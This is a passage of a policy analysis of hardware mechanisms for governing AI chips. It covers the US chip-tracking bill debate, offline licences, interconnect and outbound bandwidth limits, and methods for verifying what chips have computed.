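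The "untested" complaint is fairer, because nobody has published a test of Nvidia's software against an owner who is trying to deceive it. Nvidia and the association could both be right about what is "feasible", since they may mean different things by the word. Nvidia could mean that it can add the function to its chips, while the association could mean that its members cannot guarantee the result against smugglers.

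The association's objection also fits the first version of the bill better than the one before the committee in March, which did not require location checks because Commerce could accept audits instead. Both versions limited Commerce to techniques that were feasible on the date of enactment, though a company might still worry that Commerce would misjudge what is feasible.

Tracking could reduce chip makers' sales to customers who dislike it, and a mandate would create a market for firms that sell location technology. These financial interests are a reason to give public tests more weight than either group's assurances.

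Other opponents object to putting chip measures in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted the bill to pass without these measures, which he considered harmful to the American AI chip industry. The June amendment partly addresses the worry about competition with a yearly review of foreign chips. Commerce can waive the requirements only if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness, they are inconsistent with national security, and its other powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Companies therefore could not easily use the waiver to escape the requirements.

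### Backdoors and China's questions to Nvidia

A check that reports to someone other than the owner can look like a backdoor, a hidden way into a device. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location functions would give attackers new ways to compromise systems that run on American chips, including US allies' systems.

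China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, less than three months after Cotton introduced the bill. It asked the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

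Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He also rejected the comparison with features that find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

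Reber's argument is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a ping. In a ping, the chip signs a random number, which gives the landmark server no control over the chip. But the ping reveals roughly where the chip is, and the operator has to run the vendor's software and let it contact outside servers. A flaw in that software could let an attacker in, which is the more realistic version of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's concern.

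The June amendment only partly addresses the risk. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft used "undermine" without the adverb, so the later wording allows small risks. When Commerce considers stronger mechanisms, it must prioritize reducing risks to security and confidentiality. These provisions would not satisfy a foreign buyer who distrusts the US government, because that buyer would need a way to confirm independently that the mechanism does nothing beyond its stated purpose.

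The mistrust matters commercially because the requirement would also apply to legal exports. The US still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and under the amendment's wording those chips would need a security mechanism. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains when senators moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It was objecting to the whole package, including the sales ban, so its complaint is weak evidence of how Chinese customers would react to tracking alone.

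### Critics who want a stricter law

Other critics think the bill requires too little and acts too slowly. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the basic requirement might not take effect until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for the first study and up to two more before Commerce acts on it. These deadlines are maximums, and Rehman wants voters to press Commerce to move well ahead of them. Rehman would also make the register of chips compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

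Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. The association's March 2026 objection cannot have caused this, because the July 2025 draft already contained the one-year deadline. Companies may have lobbied earlier, however. The register was optional from the start.

The long timetable is harder to defend for pings, which existing chips can already answer, than for new hardware. A year is more reasonable for the remaining work of deciding who operates the landmarks, what happens after a failed check and how to protect owners' data under foreign privacy laws. The amendment directs Commerce to consult the public on some of these questions, and the final rule is due only 95 days after the draft regulations.

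Even on a faster timetable, the law would mainly detect smuggling. Commerce could penalise an exporter or refuse further licences after a failed check, but a chip already in China would keep working. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to prove it had one before connecting.

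## Licences that expire and limits on data links

The kind of licensing Foster wants, known as offline licensing, would make a smuggled chip stop working. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence, which it checks itself without a live connection to a regulator. Other proposals leave the chip running but slow its data links. Slow links between groups of chips would make it hard to train a large model across them, and a slow link out of a data centre would make it hard to steal a model's weights.

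### How an offline licence works

Kulp and colleagues' 2024 RAND paper, as summarised by O'Gara and colleagues, divides the scheme into three parts. A licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

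Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that needs only a firmware update:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's ID. The regulator writes a small file containing that ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and signs it with a private key.
2. When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the signature matches the regulator's public key, the ID is its own, and the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
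3. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
4. At zero the chip halts and looks for another stored licence. If it finds none, it computes nothing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal timer, which would last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim is only to turn chips on or off. The drawback is that a cycle count does not show whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions.

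These licences run out after the chip has done a certain amount of work, not on a date, so an owner could stockpile them in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that chips should attest that they have used their old licences before they receive new ones. A regulator could also require a chip to pass a location check before each renewal, as Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* proposes. A smuggled chip would then stop working when its licences ran out, without anyone having to find it.

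### How much computing a licence allows

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an H100, can do this much work in 30 days:

10¹⁵ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, needs about 39,000 chip-months at full speed, which could be 39,000 chips for one month or 13,000 for three. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at 40% of full speed the run would need about 96,000 chip-months.

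An owner of 1,000 such chips would need more than three years to reach the threshold. A regulator could therefore renew small owners' licences automatically and concentrate on the few large owners, as long as it could tell when small owners were pooling their chips. It could not tell this from the licences alone, because each chip counts only its own work.

The length of a licence also determines how quickly a regulator can stop a dangerous project. If a company had just loaded 30-day licences onto 39,000 chips, it could in principle finish an entire 10²⁶ FLOP run after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. With one-week licences, it could finish less than a quarter of the run.

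### Keys, outages and chips already in use

Petrie would give the signing key to a regulator rather than the chip maker, because the maker might hesitate to refuse its own customers. The maker could still deliver the licences through its existing servers. Anyone who stole the key could write unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each one, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The chip maker's firmware key needs equally good protection, because a thief could use it to sign firmware without a licence check.

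If the regulator lost its key, the chip maker could release firmware containing a new public key. This would not work well if the key were stolen, because an owner with forged licences would not install the update.

A short outage at the regulator would do little harm if chips had spare licences in storage. Restarts are a bigger problem, because a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. A data centre with frequent power cuts would use up its spares quickly.

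The H100 seems to have the necessary security features, including secure boot and rollback protection, but it may not have enough secure memory. Petrie wants to record used licences by burning fuses, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of free fuses. Weekly licences over five years would use about 260 fuses, not counting restarts. Monthly licences would use 60, but would give the regulator much slower control.

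The harder problem is getting the firmware onto chips that people already own. A government could compel the update, or make it a condition of future purchases or warranty coverage. These measures might persuade a large cloud company but not someone who already holds smuggled chips, so an update would mainly protect against future smuggling.

In April 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that licensing could reach chips within a year, but called the estimate rough because chip makers publish little about the relevant parts of their designs. Two years later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and cited Barnett and colleagues, who had found no working prototypes. The delay may be partly due to a lack of demand, since no government has required such licences.

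### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

A firmware lock depends on a few parts, and an attacker who gets past any one of them may unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks, called "security blocks", into each new chip. Each one controls a small but essential piece of its circuitry, such as a switch that routes data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

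Each block generates a random number and sends it through the owner to the regulator, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. The H100 has 80 billion, so the cost of 10,000 blocks is

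10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The extra silicon is therefore cheap, though fitting thousands of blocks into a layout would complicate the chip's design. Petrie's estimate that about 10 kB of data must leave the chip seems too low, since 10,000 blocks that each send a 16-byte number would produce 160 kB per renewal. That is still small for one chip, but it could matter to a data centre that strictly controls outgoing data.

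The blocks hold only the regulator's public key, so the chip contains no secret to steal. This is an advantage over location checks, which an attacker can defeat by copying a key. The blocks would still have to survive physical attacks, and Ansari points out that they would lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them.

This security also makes mistakes with the regulator's key much harder to fix, because the manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuit and no update can replace it. If the regulator lost every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working permanently. If someone stole the private key, they could license every chip built with the matching public key. Petrie recommends backups in several places, signatures from several parties, and different keys for different batches of chips.

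Outages would also do more damage than under the firmware scheme. Licences would last for days, so the regulator would have time to restore a broken connection or send licences by satellite or courier. But a chip generates new random numbers when it restarts, so the owner cannot keep spare licences for it. If a data centre lost power during an outage at the regulator, the whole site would sit idle until new licences arrived.

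The off-switch cannot run on existing chips, so it is best seen as a successor to the firmware lock, which could use the same system for approving owners.

### Limiting the links between chips

A regulator might want to let people use small numbers of AI chips freely but stop them from building a large training cluster. Developers train a big model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which exchange huge amounts of data over fast links called interconnect. Without those links, the chips can still run finished models and train smaller ones.

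Kulp and colleagues' "fixed set" design would assign each chip to a group, or pod, before sale. Chips in a pod could exchange data at full speed but would have only a slow connection to anything outside it. O'Gara and colleagues note the practical problem that chips in large clusters fail often and the owner has to be able to replace them. The "dynamic set" that Longview describes would allow approved changes to a pod's membership. Another variant would cap the number of other chips each chip may connect to, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap.

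Encryption could enforce any of these limits. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and only approved members of the cluster would receive the keys to decrypt it. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its connection to the server's CPU, but O'Gara and colleagues think it would probably need more of these circuits to encrypt NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips.

In a fixed set, the manufacturer chooses the members at the factory and nobody has to approve anything later. In a dynamic set, a regulator or another trusted body would hold the key that authorises changes. If that body lost the key or went offline, existing pods could keep working, but owners could not replace broken chips, so the pods would slowly shrink. Anyone who stole the key could combine pods into a large cluster.

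One version of the data-link limit works with existing chips and needs no keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes putting the limit in the network equipment and having inspectors and cameras check it. In its example, each pod of 128 H100s has a connection of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) to the outside, while links inside data centres often exceed 400,000 Mb/s.

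One calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each pod would send and receive about 810 gigabytes (GB) every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second each way. To answer users, it needs at most about 85 kilobytes of text per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, so a limit on the data link can in principle block training without restricting the text.

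Loading the Llama model through a 1 Mb/s connection would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. An operator could misuse these windows to exchange training data between pods. But each pod would take nearly 28,000 training steps between windows, far more than the 500 in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite.

An owner could also get round the limit with a hidden radio. One with the speed of a 5G phone would be hundreds of times faster than the permitted connection, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block signals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges between pods, so the owner would not need to break every chip, as they would to evade a licence.

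### Training over slow links

The most serious objection to link limits is that developers are learning to train models with far less communication. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange only a summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes and continue training. They can also compress the summary by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds.

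*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, an openly run project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. About 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in an ordinary data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the comparison is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that the method can match today's best models.

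Lidin and colleagues report that the chips computed for 20 minutes per round and waited only 70 seconds, over connections that sent at 110 Mb/s and received at 500 Mb/s. These figures are inconsistent, because at that compression each update is about 2 GB, which takes more than two minutes to send at 110 Mb/s. Receiving 19 other updates at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. The real connections must have been faster, or the participants must have received less data than the description implies. Even a ten-minute wait would have slowed the run without making it impractical.

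A limit at the speed of a good internet connection is therefore too weak. At Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s, sending one update would take 4.4 hours. Even if a central server averaged the updates and returned a file of the same size, the transfers would add almost nine hours of waiting to each 20-minute round.

The owner could respond by exchanging updates less often. With 500 steps between exchanges instead of 30, eight chips would compute for about 5.6 hours each round, so the nine-hour wait would make training only about 2.6 times slower. Nobody has shown that a model of this size would train well with so few exchanges. Scher and Thiergart cite good results with 500 steps for a model of 150 million parameters but worse results at 1.1 billion.

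A pod of 128 chips would gain much less from this trick, because it would finish the same 500 steps in about 21 minutes and then wait nine hours. The limit should therefore depend on the size of the pod. A pod of eight chips would get about 0.06 Mb/s, which should still be enough to answer users, since it handles less text than the larger pod.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who hides a training run in many small sites. Each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, a size that one proposed treaty would not require owners to register, and a 100 Mb/s connection. The cheapest set-ups for three well-known thresholds were:

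| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one well-planned cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows how much of the effort is wasted. Copies of the model drift apart as the number of sites grows, and small sites lack the memory for a model of the ideal size. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would get a model about as good as a normal cluster could train with a fifth of the computing. The figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments, though Rahman says the assumptions are mostly pessimistic about the developer's chances.

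Smaller experiments in 2026 reduced the need for fast links in other ways. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 16 separate GPUs over the internet, without each GPU having to update the whole model. This suggests that shrinking the pods, even to a single chip, would not by itself prevent training. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a way to compress the data that chips exchange when they share the work on very long texts. An 800-million-parameter model trained this way over 300 Mb/s links matched one trained in a fast cluster, while the uncompressed method was more than 20 times slower over the same links. In November, *SPICE* (2026) reported better training on a tight communication budget when each site sent less data to more partners.

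These models are far below the frontier, and even the Covenant run used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that decentralised training was growing about 20-fold a year and was technically feasible at frontier scale. It nevertheless concluded that decentralised developers were unlikely to gather frontier-scale computing power this decade. This conclusion is less reassuring about a state or large company that already owns thousands of pods and only has to connect them.

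Link limits still make hidden training slower and more expensive, but regulators would have to tighten them as methods improve. They also do little about work that needs less communication. Rahman notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow initial training, are easier to spread out. Scher and Thiergart add that link limits could lose their effect if developers use most of their computing to generate training data, which looks like ordinary use of a model.

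O'Gara and colleagues point out that spreading training across many sites weakens licences less than it weakens limits on data links, because each chip needs a licence wherever it is. A 10²⁶ FLOP run spread over thousands of sites still takes 39,000 chip-months, and training a model of the same quality this way takes more because some of the computation is wasted.

### Slowing the theft of model weights

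An outbound bandwidth limiter can also protect a developer from theft by capping how fast data can leave the place where the model weights are stored. A large model can take up a terabyte (TB), while the answers it sends to users are tiny. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the cap, so 1 TB at 1 MB/s takes a million seconds, or about 12 days.

Thieves can shorten this by compressing the weights, which usually take up 16 bits per parameter. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work by Brown and Mazeika suggesting that a thief could get this down to about 1 bit and repair some of the damage by retraining the model afterwards. That cuts the time by a factor of 16:

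| Cap | 1 TB, uncompressed | Same model at 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 17 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 7 days |

Seven days may be enough for a security team to notice the theft, but 17 hours could pass unnoticed over a weekend. The limiter only delays the theft, so it is of little use unless someone is watching the traffic.

If users' answers take up 80 of the permitted 100 kB/s, a thief who wants to avoid disrupting the service has only 20 kB/s left, and copying even the compressed model takes 36 days. But the cap has to be high enough to carry those answers. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s sends out up to 17 kB/s of text, so a data centre with 100,000 chips might need about 13 MB/s. A thief who could use all of that would copy the full one-terabyte model in 21 hours and the compressed version in under an hour and a half.

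The largest AI services therefore get the least protection from a single cap on the whole building. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap. Scher and Thiergart think that each token (a word or piece of a word) could take up less than 1 bit instead of 17. At 1 bit, the same data centre would need about 0.8 MB/s, and the compressed weights would take almost a day to copy. Images and video need far more bandwidth than text, so a developer might have to serve them from a separate system with less valuable models.

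Other security mechanisms would compete for the same bandwidth. If 39,000 chips, each with 10,000 of Petrie's off-switches, renewed their licences at the same time, they would send out about 6 GB of random numbers, which would take 17 hours at 100 kB/s.

No regulator needs to hold a key for this mechanism, because the developer wants it to work. The danger is an insider who can raise the cap, so the developer should require several people to approve any change. If the approvers lost their credentials, the service could continue at the old limit, but nobody could move large files out until engineers replaced the device. A broken limiter should block all traffic, even though this cuts off customers. Otherwise, a thief could remove the protection by damaging the device.

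The limiter can sit on the network connection, so existing chips need no changes. Longview notes that a basic software limit is easy to build, but one that resists a foreign government or an employee with privileged access is hard. Even a perfect limiter would not stop an employee from carrying data out on a storage drive.

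## Proving what a chip has computed

Licences cap how much a chip computes, and slow links limit which other chips it can work with, but neither shows what the chip computed. An inspector inside the data centre can't see this either, because racks of H100s look the same whether they are training a model to design medicines or one to write malicious software. The two jobs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data (Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 2023), which developers keep secret.

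Workload attestation means making verifiable claims about the computations a chip has performed. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish claims about the amount of computing, the type of work (AI or something else, training or use) and details such as the training data. Claims about these details are the hardest to prove because the evidence is also the developer's most valuable property.

Claims about training and inference need different evidence. A training claim concerns how a model got its weights, for example how much computing went into it and whether the data included material on weapons. An inference claim concerns which model produced a particular answer. Even if every claim is true, the same chips may also have done undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared work on known chips as a separate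 task.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether the declared training or answers are genuine | Stored records and a jointly trusted cluster | The cluster and the chips' logs |
| Confidential computing | Which software a chip loaded and, with signed records, what it produced | Suitable chips and approved software | The chip maker |
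| Performance counters | How much work a chip did | Little for basic readings, a lot for detailed ones | The software that reads the counters |
| Power and network sensors | Whether the chips are doing undeclared work | Extra devices and physical access | The sensors and whoever installed them |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a specified calculation was correct | Often hundreds or thousands of times the original computing | The mathematics of the proof |

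### Shavit's scheme for training

Shavit's scheme combines records made by the chips with records kept by the developer:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of that copy. The chip either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
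2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the logged hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript that accounts for it.
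4. The developer loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier picks a checkpoint *W*ᵢ, reruns the next *k* training steps, and compares the result *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ with the declared checkpoint *W*ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if ‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε, where ε is a small permitted difference.
5. Programs in the cluster test whether the transcript obeys the rules, for instance by adding up the computing or running agreed benchmarks. The verifier learns the verdict without seeing the data or the weights.

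The snapshots come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The hash stops the developer from changing the copy later. An honest developer can easily explain a snapshot, since the data, settings and seed almost completely determine the weights, but a dishonest one has to invent a different training history that leads to the same weights.

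Nobody has proved that inventing such a training history is hard enough. Step 4 comes from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 to show who trained a model. Other researchers have since fooled the original version. Shavit's version must withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

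Some defences make forgery harder. If every run has to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator, a developer cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. The developer can also be required to log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights the chips will record. Logging the data in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training.

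The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Chips that model the climate have no weights to log. Shavit had no reliable way to tell them from chips that train neural networks, so the scheme would have to exempt some chips until someone found a way. Scher and Thiergart estimated that weight logging on chips was one to five years away.

### How many chips and segments to check

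The number of inspections needed depends mainly on how large a share of the world's chips a forbidden run would occupy. One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, completed in 30 days using some of a total of 10 million H100s. The run needs about 49,000 chips at full speed, or 0.49% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will record the run at least once. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.47% chance of holding evidence. Inspectors would have to examine about 500 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of finding evidence of such a run.

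That number is manageable, but it rises quickly for smaller runs. Catching a training run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP) among the same chips would take 2.4 million inspections a year. The scheme is also guaranteed to work only for runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit shows nothing illegal.

Once inspectors have a transcript, they have to decide how much of it to rerun. If a fraction *f* of its segments is false and the verifier reruns *n* segments at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

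1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

As with random inspections for altered chips, when *f* is 1%, rerunning 299 randomly chosen segments gives the verifier a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs 2,995 reruns for the same chance.

The 299 reruns are enough however long the training lasted, so cutting the transcript into shorter segments reduces the computing the verifier has to repeat. The verifier would repeat 30% of the original computing with 1,000 segments but only 3% with 10,000, though at a terabyte per checkpoint the developer would then have to store 10 petabytes. Shavit expects developers to resist an overhead of 20% much more than one of 1%.

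The formula assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If a good forgery passes half the time, the verifier needs 598 reruns instead of 299. Even 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a fine-tuning service that records intermediate results as it works and later reruns samples of them in trusted hardware. This made training 11–36% more expensive. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the service had to store 179–304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Shavit's scheme keeps much less detailed records, so it could well be cheaper, but there are no comparable measurements for it.

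### When an honest rerun gives a different result

Step 4 allows a small difference because even an honest rerun rarely matches the original exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. It would calculate 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010.

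A GPU divides long sums among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines them can vary with the chip model and even between runs on the same chip. Training feeds each result into the next step, so the differences build up. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that a verifier cannot simply compare two outputs, because correct work may not match bit for bit.

One answer is to choose the permitted difference, ε, carefully. If it is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, a dishonest developer can hide changes within it. Location checks have the same problem in deciding how slow a reply can be. *OVIG* (2026) sets its limit from the variation observed in honest runs. It compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, and saves computing by auditing only part of the work.

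Other researchers try to remove the differences altogether. *Verde* (2025) provides a library called RepOps that performs common operations in a fixed order on any hardware. Developers normally tune these operations to each chip, so fixing the order might make them slower. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) round intermediate results so that tiny errors cannot accumulate. *Hawkeye* is an attempt to let the auditor reproduce the GPU's arithmetic, including its rounding.

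Exact replay would make verification much stronger, because ε could be zero and a forger would have no tolerance to exploit. But the developer would have to use the reproducible software from the start of training, because a verifier cannot add it to a finished run.

### Checking a model's answers

Inference is easier to replay because each answer is a separate, fairly short calculation. The verifier needs the model, the user's input and the random numbers used to choose each token. *DiFR* (2025) replays answers with the same random numbers and can detect subtle changes to the declared set-up. It has not been tried on speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up answers by using a quick method to draft several tokens for the main model to check.

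Rounding can also make the answer to the same question depend on how busy the provider is. The provider processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, and so the rounding. Two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer operations that give the same result for any batch size.

*LLM-42* (2026) objects that this approach requires engineers to rewrite much of the low-level code. It proposes letting the model generate text as usual, then recomputing the tokens in a fixed order before the user sees them. If the two versions differ, the system goes back and corrects the text. Customers want reproducible answers for reasons other than verification, so verifiers may not have to pay for this part of the technology.

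A successful replay shows that the declared model could have produced the answer, but not how that model was trained. To link the answer to a training run, a verifier would have to check that the weights in use have the same hash as the final checkpoint in an approved transcript.

### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

Replay needs a second set of chips that both sides trust. Confidential computing, which runs work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), would instead let the original chips attest to their own work. Nvidia introduced it on the H100, but that version could protect only single-GPU jobs. As late as April 2026, Ansari called this the technique's central limitation, since frontier training uses thousands of GPUs.

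Nvidia's Blackwell chips have since removed part of that obstacle. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chips encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs as well as the link to the CPU. When the system starts, the CPU and the GPUs produce signed measurements of the software they have loaded. The GPUs release the session keys only after these measurements pass a check.

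This is a large step forward for customers who want to keep their data secret from a cloud company. It is less useful to a regulator, because the measurement identifies the software but not what the software does when it runs. An approved training program can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, depending on the data.

Baker and colleagues propose "workload certificates", in which approved software would record the code, data and starting model that went into a job and what came out, and the chip would sign the record. A developer could still discard an unfavourable certificate, so secure boot would have to make the chip produce one for every job. Software developers have released a limited open-source version, but nobody has built a comprehensive one. One hard problem is recognising weights and data that a developer has disguised.

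Confidential computing is closer to practical use for testing finished models. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations.

The verifier has to trust the chip maker's design and the keys inside the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that current products are trustworthy enough for rival states to rely on. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but replacing 4 million H100s because of a hardware flaw would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each. An owner can also attack the chip physically, which requires a different kind of protection.

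### Counters and classifiers

A regulator who only wants to know how much a chip computed may not need a TEE. The H100's debugging counters already measure arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. If a chip's counter shows 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for a month and the owner has declared only 1 × 10²¹, the owner would have to explain the difference. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest form of metering but also the weakest, because firmware can access them.

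Reading the more detailed counters can also slow a job greatly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring system called WAVE that adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Basic readings such as power, temperature and memory use can be collected with almost no overhead.

These basic readings may be enough to identify the type of work. A workload classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise training, inference and other jobs. Such classifiers are often cited as identifying AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Ansari traces this result to classifiers trained on datasets such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster. Nobody in the test was trying to hide their training, so the figure applies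 only to cooperative users.

Rahman and Tajdari added the missing test against deliberate disguise. They collected basic readings once a second from nine Nvidia GPU models, then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier meant to detect it. The classifier's overall accuracy was 98.2%. When they left one type of disguise out of its training and then tested it on that type, accuracy fell below 90% for 5 of the 20 types. The lowest accuracy was 43%, for a disguise that mixed light fine-tuning with inference.

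Even 98% accuracy would produce many false positives. The classifier caught 98.9% of training runs but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips were secretly being used for training, one round of checks would flag about 99 of them, along with about 303 chips doing other work. Regulators could use such a tool to choose where to investigate, but they could not punish anyone based on a single flag.

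The more serious weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. The operator could replay an old recording of permitted work while the chip trains something else, and a better classifier would not solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a hardware-enabled mechanism protects the readings, so their results show what a verifier could learn if someone built that protection.

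### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200. They recorded five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

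Training is detectable mostly when it updates the weights, a step that moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the current drops briefly in a recognisable way. Disguising this pattern made training 28–69% slower in the experiments. The classifier still detected training under three of four unfamiliar disguises at least 99% of the time. For the fourth, which was again light fine-tuning mixed with inference, it detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule for detecting the drop in current.

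In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the verifier first records the power signature of each kind of work the operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. The verifier therefore doesn't have to anticipate disguises, and an operator hiding a training run has to imitate the declared work closely instead of merely avoiding the look of training.

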